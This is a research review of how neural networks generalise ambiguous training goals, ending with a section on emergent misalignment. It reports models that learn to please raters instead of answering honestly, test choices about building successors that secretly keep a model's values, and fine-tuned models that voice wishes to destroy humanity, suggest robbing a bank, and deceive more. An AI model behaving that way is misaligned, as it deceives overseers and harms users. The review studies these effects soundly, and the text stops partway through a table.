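Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which features of a goal carry over to new objects. They trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested the resulting 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 colored shapes.

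The agents never had to choose between objects during training, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often reach the object with the higher score. The prediction was right for 89.7% of the pairs they had not used to set the scores.

Shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Color also dominated in the images Scimeca and colleagues used. So color is not always the more available feature, and the way a game draws its objects may matter as much as the network.

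Brown and Young explain the agents' choices with a small model. Each feature has a value, and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object changes the numbers underlying these values by the smallest amount that brings the object's score up to a target. Gradient descent follows the same rule when it moves a linear model to the nearest interpolating solution.

For example, suppose shape has twice the strength of color and the target score is 1. Training on a red cross is then the two-weight problem with input (2, 1), and the cross shape contributes 80% of the score.

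| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Black cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

After the first stage, a black cross scores 0.80, so the remaining error is small and the agent learns little about black in the second stage. Red keeps its value because no red object appears in that stage. The model predicts that the agent will choose a red ring over a black ring, even though the agent was last trained on a black object.

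The trained agents showed all three effects. Values from the first stage persisted, a feature shared by both stages became stronger, and the shared feature limited how much value the new feature gained. The model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the behavior of agents with two.

A version of the model that ignored training order predicted almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. The experiment also used a single type of network and one random seed per agent. Even so, ten numbers per agent can predict much of the behavior of networks with 4.8 million weights, which is encouraging.

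### When honesty and approval coincide

The same ambiguity can arise when developers train a system to answer questions truthfully. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is optimal for both in every training situation. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other situations.

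Suppose human raters reward a language model's answers and make no mistakes during training. An honest model and a model that predicts what the raters will approve then earn the same reward on every training question. They differ only on questions the raters would get wrong. The raters are already perfect on the training questions, so improving their accuracy there can't separate the two models.

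The theorem proves that the approval-predicting model is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. If the experiments on images and games are a guide, the outcome depends on which rule the model learns faster. That may depend on pretraining, since a model that has read a lot of human writing could already be good at applying both.

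## Do repeated runs of the same training settle on the same rule?

Often they don't. When researchers train the same network many times and change only the random seed, runs with nearly identical test accuracy can follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs. It can be impossible to predict which rule a single run will follow, but the share of runs that follow each rule is much more predictable and depends on the training data, the number of layers and weight decay.

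### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MultiNLI. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

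On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks for shared words gets these pairs wrong, and guessing would score 50%.

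| Type of sentence pair | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Added phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor") | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Some differences between runs are only luck in which test examples each model gets right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on another task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained models. Luck can't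 explain the range in the first row of the table, because even with only 100 test sentences it would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

In the last row, unlike the others, all 100 models fail. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this contrast to separate two causes of failure. Sometimes a misleading feature helps predict the labels in the training data, such as the ink marks that doctors draw around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A model then has to use the feature to get the best test score, so every training run should produce the same defect. The other cause is underspecification, which means that the training procedure can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may fail in different ways.

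"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tests for underspecification by retraining a model with different random seeds and comparing the copies on inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior. It reports differences between seeds in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

The test can miss cases where the data leave the choice of rule open, because the copies may still agree. Scimeca and colleagues, for example, found that their image networks favored nearly the same cues from every random start. Copies disagree only if the training procedure's bias toward one rule is weak enough for the random seed to outweigh it.

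### Different rules in different regions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined where the same 100 BERT models lie in weight space. They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them:

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If two linear models trained with squared error both fit the training data exactly, then every point on the straight line between their weights does too, so the loss stays at zero along that line. The loss can rise along the line between two neural networks that fit the data exactly.

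Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the word-overlap sentences with the five that did worst. The loss stayed low between models in the same group but rose between models from different groups. When they grouped all the models by how much the loss rose between them, two clusters appeared. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, though they still used some shortcuts. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Cluster membership predicted performance on the word-overlap sentences much better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did.

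They also followed models during fine-tuning on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions. In the word-overlap cluster, models near the edge sometimes drifted toward the other cluster, but models near the center moved further in. More training would therefore not have moved most of the models in this cluster to the other one.

The clusters are not perfectly interchangeable on the training distribution, because their ordinary test performance differs somewhat. Their behavior also changes gradually near the boundary. Still, because of the barriers, the local ensembles score could miss a whole cluster of models that follow another rule.

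### Runs that keep changing rules

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which may already favor certain rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from random weights to turn English statements into questions. Two rules fit all the training questions. Take the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
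- The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

In the training questions, the first auxiliary is always the main one, so the linear and hierarchical rules agree. On test sentences where they disagree, a model scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

The models also learned to copy statements. This part of the data contained no examples of forming questions, but it strongly affected which rule the models learned. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the copying data was left out, or when every copied statement had its relative clause at the end. When every copied statement had a relative clause in the middle, as in the unicorn example, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues explain that a clause in the middle separates a verb from its subject,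 so a model that tracks sentence structure can predict the verb more easily than one that uses only nearby words.

Every run reached 100% accuracy on ordinary test questions, and the training loss was stable and similar across seeds. But in some runs, accuracy on the sentences where the rules give different answers swung back and forth for much of training. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in this accuracy from one save to the next. In all five mixtures of copied statements they compared, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% on these sentences, while the unstable ones could end anywhere in between. Mixtures with substantial amounts of both sentence types produced more unstable runs.

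On the original data set, all the runs fell to 0% at about the time the training loss converged. Many then began to use the hierarchical rule, and some kept fluctuating even as the learning rate fell. The rule a model follows can therefore change repeatedly without a visible change in the training loss, and an unstable run's final rule depends partly on when training stops. Weight decay probably isn't responsible, because a later study that followed the same training procedure lists no weight decay.

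The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With clauses in the middle of every copied statement, there were three patterns:

| Distinct structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but without a general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule |

With only one structure, the models used the hierarchical rule on sentences similar to the ones they had copied and behaved almost randomly on very different ones. This behavior is closer to memorization than to either general rule.

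### Random for one run, predictable for many

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question task with 80 seeds for each setting and twice as many training steps. When 10% of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, the models split into a group at 0% and a group between 80% and 100%, so an average over the runs describes almost none of them. Even when all the copied statements had such a clause, some models followed the linear rule.

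Larger models were more consistent individually but differed more from one another. When 90% of the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule, most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in arithmetic. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. That share changed abruptly between two and three layers, probably because shallower networks lack the capacity for the task. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers measured the loss instead of the share of exactly correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause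 the split.

They also tested the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, each time training the whole model further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near zero on a standard multiple-choice test. At 10%, some scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

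This experiment is weaker evidence about rules, because the models that failed had mainly just not learned the answer format. All the runs also started with most of the same pretrained weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much models would differ if all of pretraining were repeated.

### Why small differences can produce two groups

In the two-weight network, random starts produce a single broad range of outputs on (2, −1), with no gap between runs that turn the machine left and runs that turn it right. A model with more layers can amplify small differences until nearly every run relies on just one feature.

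Suppose each coefficient is a product of four equal weights, βᵢ = uᵢ⁴. The training input is (1, 1) and the target is 1, so any coefficients that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With infinitesimal steps, each uᵢ grows in proportion to its own cube, and the difference

1/u₁² − 1/u₂²

never changes. If u₁ starts at 0.11 and u₂ at 0.10, this difference is −17.4, and training ends with β₁ = 0.997 and β₂ = 0.003. A 10% advantage at the start has become almost complete reliance on x₁. The output on (1, −1), where the features conflict, is 0.99. An ordinary linear model trained from the weights (0.11, 0.10) would output only 0.01.

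If both starting values are drawn at random, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.01, the output on (1, −1) is above 0.9 or below −0.9 in about nine runs out of ten. The two outcomes are equally likely, but making x₁ stronger in the training input changes their probabilities smoothly.

| Training input | Share of runs that rely mainly on x₂ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50% |
| (1.1, 1) | 37% |
| (1.2, 1) | 26% |
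| (1.5, 1) | 8% |
| (2, 1) | 1% |

This is only an illustration, and transformers may form groups for other reasons. But it shows how the rule a single run learns can be random even when the share of runs that learn each rule is predictable. It also shows why, when a few runs all learn the same rule, that may reflect only a strong tendency.

Ruling out a less common outcome also takes many runs. If ten independent runs all follow the same rule, up to 26% of future runs could still follow a different one, at the 95% confidence level. If 80 runs agree, the limit falls to about 4%. Developers rarely have even ten full training runs of a large model to compare.

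### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested how depth and weight decay affect the odds that a network learns one rule rather than another. They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket sequences as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data, because every training sequence satisfied both or neither. The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

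All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test sequences. Li and colleagues then tested them on sequences such as ")(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

| Layers | Models | Followed counting on every sequence | Followed nesting on at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Of the 66 models that followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer and none had two. One-layer models never learned nesting, which may reflect a limit on what they can easily learn. Two- and three-layer models learned both rules, at least approximately, so the difference between them looks more like a bias toward one rule than a limit on what they can learn. Two-layer models tended toward nesting more than three-layer models did, so adding layers doesn't always favor the more complex rule. The number of attention heads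 per layer had no significant effect.

Weight decay made runs more alike, but it pushed one- and three-layer models toward counting and two-layer models toward nesting. Without decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer models used neither rule on the separating sequences. They accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket, although this shortcut would have failed on the training data. With decay, every one-layer model learned to count.

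Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training. The models learned to suppress it on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones, and weight decay removed it. Weight decay has a similar effect on weights from dead pixels, which also don't affect the training outputs.

The paper concludes that models follow distinct rules rather than varying along a continuum. The table only partly supports this, because 176 of the 270 models fall between its two cutoffs. Some of these used the first-bracket shortcut, but many others applied a rule inconsistently.

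Depth, width and weight decay predicted the outcome well only for settings that Li and colleagues had already sampled. Given one model that followed nesting and one that didn't, a predictor based on these settings ranked them correctly 95% of the time. For combinations of depth and weight decay that were not in its training data, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

For these new combinations, the models' attention patterns were better predictors, at 73%. The researchers used only ordinary sequences to look for attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Switching off some of these heads made models follow the nesting rule more often, so a pattern can help predict a rule without helping to produce it.

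### What a random seed changes

A seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data. McCoy and colleagues and Qin and colleagues varied the two together, so their results can't show which one matters more. Li and colleagues trained every setting with five seeds for the weights and three for the order, in all combinations. The two had about equal influence. Changing either one often moved accuracy on the separating sequences by at least 10 points, and in extreme cases by more than 90.

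Data order matters either because the networks are nonlinear or because of the optimizer. In a linear model trained to zero squared error by plain SGD with small steps, the order has no effect, because training always ends at the interpolating solution nearest the starting weights. Initialization memory also can't fully explain which rule a network learns, since two networks with identical starting weights can learn different rules.

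Hardware noise is a third source of variation. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of this noise, and the BERT and grammar experiments did not isolate it. To isolate it, researchers would have to repeat runs with the same starting weights and data order.

In the four-weight example, rounding errors would matter only if the two starting values were almost exactly equal. They might matter more in a run that keeps swinging between rules, where a tiny difference has many chances to grow.

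## How far do pretrained weights settle what a fine-tuned model does on unseen inputs?

A fine-tuned model's behavior on unseen inputs often depends more on its pretrained weights than on the fine-tuning data. Short fine-tuning at a low learning rate changes the weights little along most directions in weight space, and behavior on unfamiliar inputs can depend heavily on those directions. But the pretrained weights don't fully determine that behavior. Fine-tuning with a new, randomly initialized output layer can degrade good pretrained features, and copies fine-tuned from the same weights can still learn different rules.

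### An informative starting point

Fine-tuning and training from scratch can minimize the same loss. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the two methods then differ only in their starting weights.

Suppose one developer pretrains the two-weight network to output 1.5x₁, which gives the weights (1.5, 0), and another pretrains it to output 3x₂, which gives (0, 3). Both networks output 3 on the input (2, 1). Each developer then fine-tunes on the usual example, (2, 1) with target 2.

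| Pretrained rule | Output on (2, 1), before and after | Output on (2, −1), before | Output on (2, −1), after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x₁ | 3, then 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3x₂ | 3, then 2 | −3 | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning lowers both outputs on (2, −1) by 0.6, so the gap between the networks stays at 6. This is the null-space result for linear models, except that the starting weights are pretrained instead of random. Weight decay would eventually close the gap, but in the short fine-tuning run considered earlier it shrinks each weight by only about 0.01%.

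Large models have far more directions that fine-tuning can't reach. A run of 1,000 steps moves the weights along at most 1,000 independent directions. In a model with 100 million weights, the weights keep their pretrained position along every direction perpendicular to those. Fine-tuning can still change the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, because its output on them may also depend on the directions in which the weights moved, as it does for (2, −1) here.

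### When fine-tuning resembles kernel training

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether fine-tuning a language model is close to training a linear model. They define kernel behavior by two conditions:

- **Linearization.** The gradients correctly predict, to a good approximation, how each step changes the outputs.
- **Fixed features.** The gradients stay about the same as they were before fine-tuning.

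If both hold, we can use the kernel K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′) from the earlier section, but with the gradients taken at the pretrained weights instead of random ones. Pretraining then determines both the initial function and how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on another.

Malladi and colleagues' theorem requires a pretrained model that is already nearly right on the new task. A prompt can help by turning that task into one the model learned in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, a developer can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". If the model's error on every example before fine-tuning vanishes as its width goes to infinity, fine-tuning with the prompt shows kernel behavior in that limit. The theorem excludes models with a new random output layer, because they start with large errors however wide they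 are.

They tested this with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier that used only the pretrained model's kernel. On 12 tasks, the kernel classifier consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Eight of these tasks also showed kernel behavior during fine-tuning. With 16 examples per label, the kernel classifier scored 88.3% on one set of film reviews, against 89.0% for fine-tuning with SGD. It did much worse at sorting questions by type, scoring 56.0% against 80.3%. The prompt for that task was only a colon, which gave the model little information about the task.

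The linearization test was lenient, since the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary test data, so these results don't show how well the kernel predicts outputs on out-of-distribution inputs. One of the tasks that failed the test was MultiNLI, on which the hundred copies of BERT learned different rules. Those copies also had a new random classifier on top.

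Fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which behaves much like sign descent early in training. The kernel is then g(x)·sign(g(x′)). In the two-weight network, lowering the output on (2, 1) by 1 lowers the output on (2, −1) by 1/3 instead of 3/5. The two pretrained networks' outputs on (2, −1) end at 2.67 and −3.33, still 6 apart.

### What low-rank adapters exclude

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters, a method called LoRA. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product of two small matrices:

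new weight matrix = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × k and A is k × n, where k is small. B starts with random values and A starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model.

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and k = 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The added product depends on at most eight directions in the layer's input, so an input perpendicular to all eight produces the same output as it did with the pretrained matrix alone. LoRA therefore cannot make any change to this matrix that needs more than eight independent directions.

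This restriction may matter less than it seems. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with SGD shows kernel behavior, LoRA with a large enough k has nearly the same kernel on the fine-tuning examples. The kernel consists of inner products between gradients, and LoRA's random matrix B approximately preserves these products when it compresses the gradients. Both methods then learn the task in almost the same way, so LoRA doesn't necessarily preserve more of the pretrained behavior than full fine-tuning does. The theorem doesn't cover Adam or fine-tuning outside the kernel regime.

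### More pretraining changes which rule wins

Pretraining can also change which rule a model learns when two rules fit the fine-tuning data. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues built 20 classification tasks of this kind in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no negative sentence had either feature. The test sentences had one feature without the other.

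They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three on each of four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. Across 3,471 fine-tuning runs, they varied the task, the learning rate and the share of training examples that supported the linguistic rule over the surface one.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of separating examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
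|---|---|
| 1 million | No complete switch even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

When no training examples separated the two rules, only the public model often used the linguistic rule, and even that model used the surface rule much of the time. Which rule a model used also depended on the particular features. Most models did not use sentence length, but they tended strongly to classify by whether the sentence was in title case.

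When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models with less pretraining on data where only one feature predicted the label, nearly all of them learned the linguistic features too, though models with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned two of the features poorly. So models acquire a feature much earlier than they acquire a preference for using it. The comparison with the public model does not isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining, because that model was also larger than some of the others and had seen more kinds of text.

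### Features that are easy to extract

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model depends on how easily a classifier can extract it after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for using it. This would explain why fine-tuned models often seem, in tests, not to rely on the rich linguistic structure that simple classifiers can read from a pretrained model's internal representations. If a structural feature is as easy to extract as the identity of a word, a model may need few or no examples that distinguish the two to prefer the structural rule.

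This resembles the effect of availability in networks trained from scratch, except that pretraining sets the availability, for example by strengthening one internal feature relative to another. But Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability causes the preference. Pretraining might make a feature easy to extract and separately make the model likely to use it.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on the internal features of small networks that had already learned both an easy and a hard feature. The classifiers used both features equally when the two were equally but weakly predictive of a new label, but relied strongly on the easier one when both were highly predictive. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable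 Features* (2023) reports the same kind of bias in language models fine-tuned with rewards instead of target answers.

A prompt can reveal such preferences without changing any weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), the prompts contained worked examples that fit two rules, the usual one for the task and a distracting one. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, chose the usual rule more often than GPT-3 did. So later training can also change a model's preferences, and the study does not explain how pretraining produced GPT-3's.

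Even a shared pretrained start doesn't always settle the rule, as the hundred copies of BERT showed.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning may lose some of the benefit of a pretrained feature, even when that feature is exactly right. Kumar and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network, where a pretrained layer extracts features and a new output layer, the head, combines them. They compared full fine-tuning, which trains both layers, with linear probing, which trains only the head.

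In the two-weight problem, suppose the intended rule is to copy x₁ and pretraining has already found the feature b = (1, 0). The output is v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the new head. Linear probing on the usual example, (2, 1) with target 2, sets v to 1, so the model copies x₁ perfectly. Full fine-tuning also changes b, but only along the training input (2, 1).

| Method | Final weights, v·b | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (2, −1) |
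|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | (0.95, 0.10) | 2 | 1.81 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at −1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The problem is clearest in the third row, where the head starts with the wrong sign and training flips the feature's response to (2, 1) instead of flipping the head. The feature's response to the perpendicular input (1, −2) can't change, so the network outputs −1 there when it should output 1. Starting with linear probing avoids this because the error is already zero when full fine-tuning begins.

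Kumar and colleagues prove that, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's error on sufficiently different data becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. This holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. They assume that the features overlap with the training inputs but don't lie entirely within their span.

They then tested image networks on ten shifts between training and test data. The last column below shows one of these shifts, in which the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

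| Method | Familiar data, average (%) | Shifted data, average (%) | From sketches to other images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The other two closely resembled the training data. Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and linear probing 67.1%.

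The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. In one data set, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images almost as much as those of familiar images (0.0167 versus 0.0188 on average), whereas in the linear theory, features perpendicular to the training data don't move at all. There is stronger evidence in the fact that starting from a trained output layer made both changes almost 20 times smaller. This fits the kernel results, where avoiding a new random output layer also kept the model close to its pretrained state.

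### Pretraining text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI systems in pretraining text affect how a model later behaves as an AI assistant. They compared language models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the web text. For others, they added synthetic documents in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added them throughout training.

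Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered two possible actions, such as building a successor that follows its developers' specification or one that secretly preserves the model's own values. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the rest. They then post-trained the models identically, first on about two million example conversations and then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

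The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on the 2,671 questions. After post-training, the prompt introduced the model as an AI assistant.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good behavior added only at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 |
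| Bad behavior added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad behavior added only at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |

Before post-training, the model with good examples throughout chose the bad action 35.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Afterwards the gap was 28.6 points, so post-training removed about a fifth of it, and up to two fifths with other prompts. The gap also appeared on the held-out questions, where, before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 39.6% of the time and the model with good examples 5.9%.

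The results for bad behavior are harder to explain. Post-training reversed the effect of bad examples added throughout pretraining, and the model trained on them ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Bad examples added only at the end of pretraining still had a harmful effect after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure might make bad behavior easier for post-training to target.

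The pretrained tendencies didn't return when the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code; the rates stayed near their post-training levels. By contrast, a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues found that language models tend to revert toward their pretrained behavior. Good examples in pretraining also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in a much broader range of situations.

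Post-training may have left so much of the gap because its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI, and because it didn't include reinforcement learning. With the same prompt, two public models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the bad action 13.0% and 13.6% of the time, so a developer can reach a low rate without these synthetic documents. Choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do when it can act.

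### What fixed the pretrained weights?

Explaining a fine-tuned model's behavior by its pretrained weights leaves open what determined those weights. Pretraining usually starts from random weights, but it can erase much more of its starting point than fine-tuning can. If Tice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, a common value, a weight that received no gradient would keep about 16% of its starting value over the main stage of pretraining. It would keep about 98% of its value over the training on example conversations.

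The pretraining data are also much broader. Two rules may agree on every example in a small fine-tuning set but differ somewhere in billions of words of pretraining text. The results of Warstadt and colleagues suggest that a model needs a great deal of such text before it prefers the linguistic rule.

The content of the pretraining text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. Web text describes AI systems that behave well and others that behave badly, and a model trained to predict it has to learn to continue both kinds of description. Changing about 1% of the text changed which behavior the model favored when answering as an AI.

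The effect of the random seed is less clear. Each of these models took about 20,000 GPU hours to train, so Tice and colleagues trained only one per mixture of text, and their error bars reflect only differences in prompt wording. They cite a 2025 study of fifty pretraining runs by van der Wal and colleagues as evidence that training is stable across seeds. That study makes a large seed effect less likely, but the copies of BERT also had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test sentences. To measure how the seed affects which rule a model learns, researchers would have to repeat pretraining with different seeds, fine-tune every copy on the same ambiguous data, and test the copies on inputs where the rules disagree.

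## Why can narrow fine-tuning change behavior far outside its data?

A fine-tuning set containing only coding tasks does not determine how a model answers questions about marriage or boredom. Fine-tuning can still change those answers because they depend on some of the same internal features as the code. In the best-known case, training on insecure code led language models to make misogynistic remarks and express a wish to destroy humanity.

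### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, in work later published in *Nature*, and called it emergent misalignment. Their data consist of 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contains a security flaw, such as one that lets attackers run their own database commands. None of the answers mention the flaw. After fine-tuning models on this data, they asked them eight questions unrelated to code, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

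Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 32 billion weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found more misalignment on all six of its benchmarks, with the largest increase on deception (23.1 percentage points). But the same paper cites a 2025 study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B.

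The misalignment depends on the insecure answers, not only on the coding topic. Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same requests with either insecure or secure code. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, 3.3 percentage points more than the one trained on secure code (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ran similar controls for twelve harmful data sets and eight open models, and the rate of misaligned answers stayed near zero in the models trained on harmless answers.

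The apparent purpose of the code matters too. When Drake and Eberstadt added to the training prompts a statement that the insecure code was for a legitimate security exercise, the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to zero. The statement also weakened the narrow habit of writing insecure code. In tests without the statement, 10% of the model's coherent code was insecure, down from about 28%.

Fine-tuning on data other than code, even harmless data, can also change behavior broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. In later work on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained models to give outdated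 19th-century names for birds. The models then behaved in general as if they were living in the 19th century, according to the summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026).

### Broad and narrow solutions

A version of the two-weight network shows how such a change can spread. Suppose the output measures how harmful an answer is. The first input is a feature that all answers share, such as the character the model adopts, and the second is a feature present only when the model writes code. A coding request has inputs (2, 1), and a general question has inputs (2, 0). Both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning target for coding requests is 2.

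| Fine-tuning | Final weights | Output on a general question |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests only | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Coding requests only, second weight frozen | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Coding requests, plus general questions with target 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Coding requests whose stated purpose removes the shared feature | (0, 2) | 0 |

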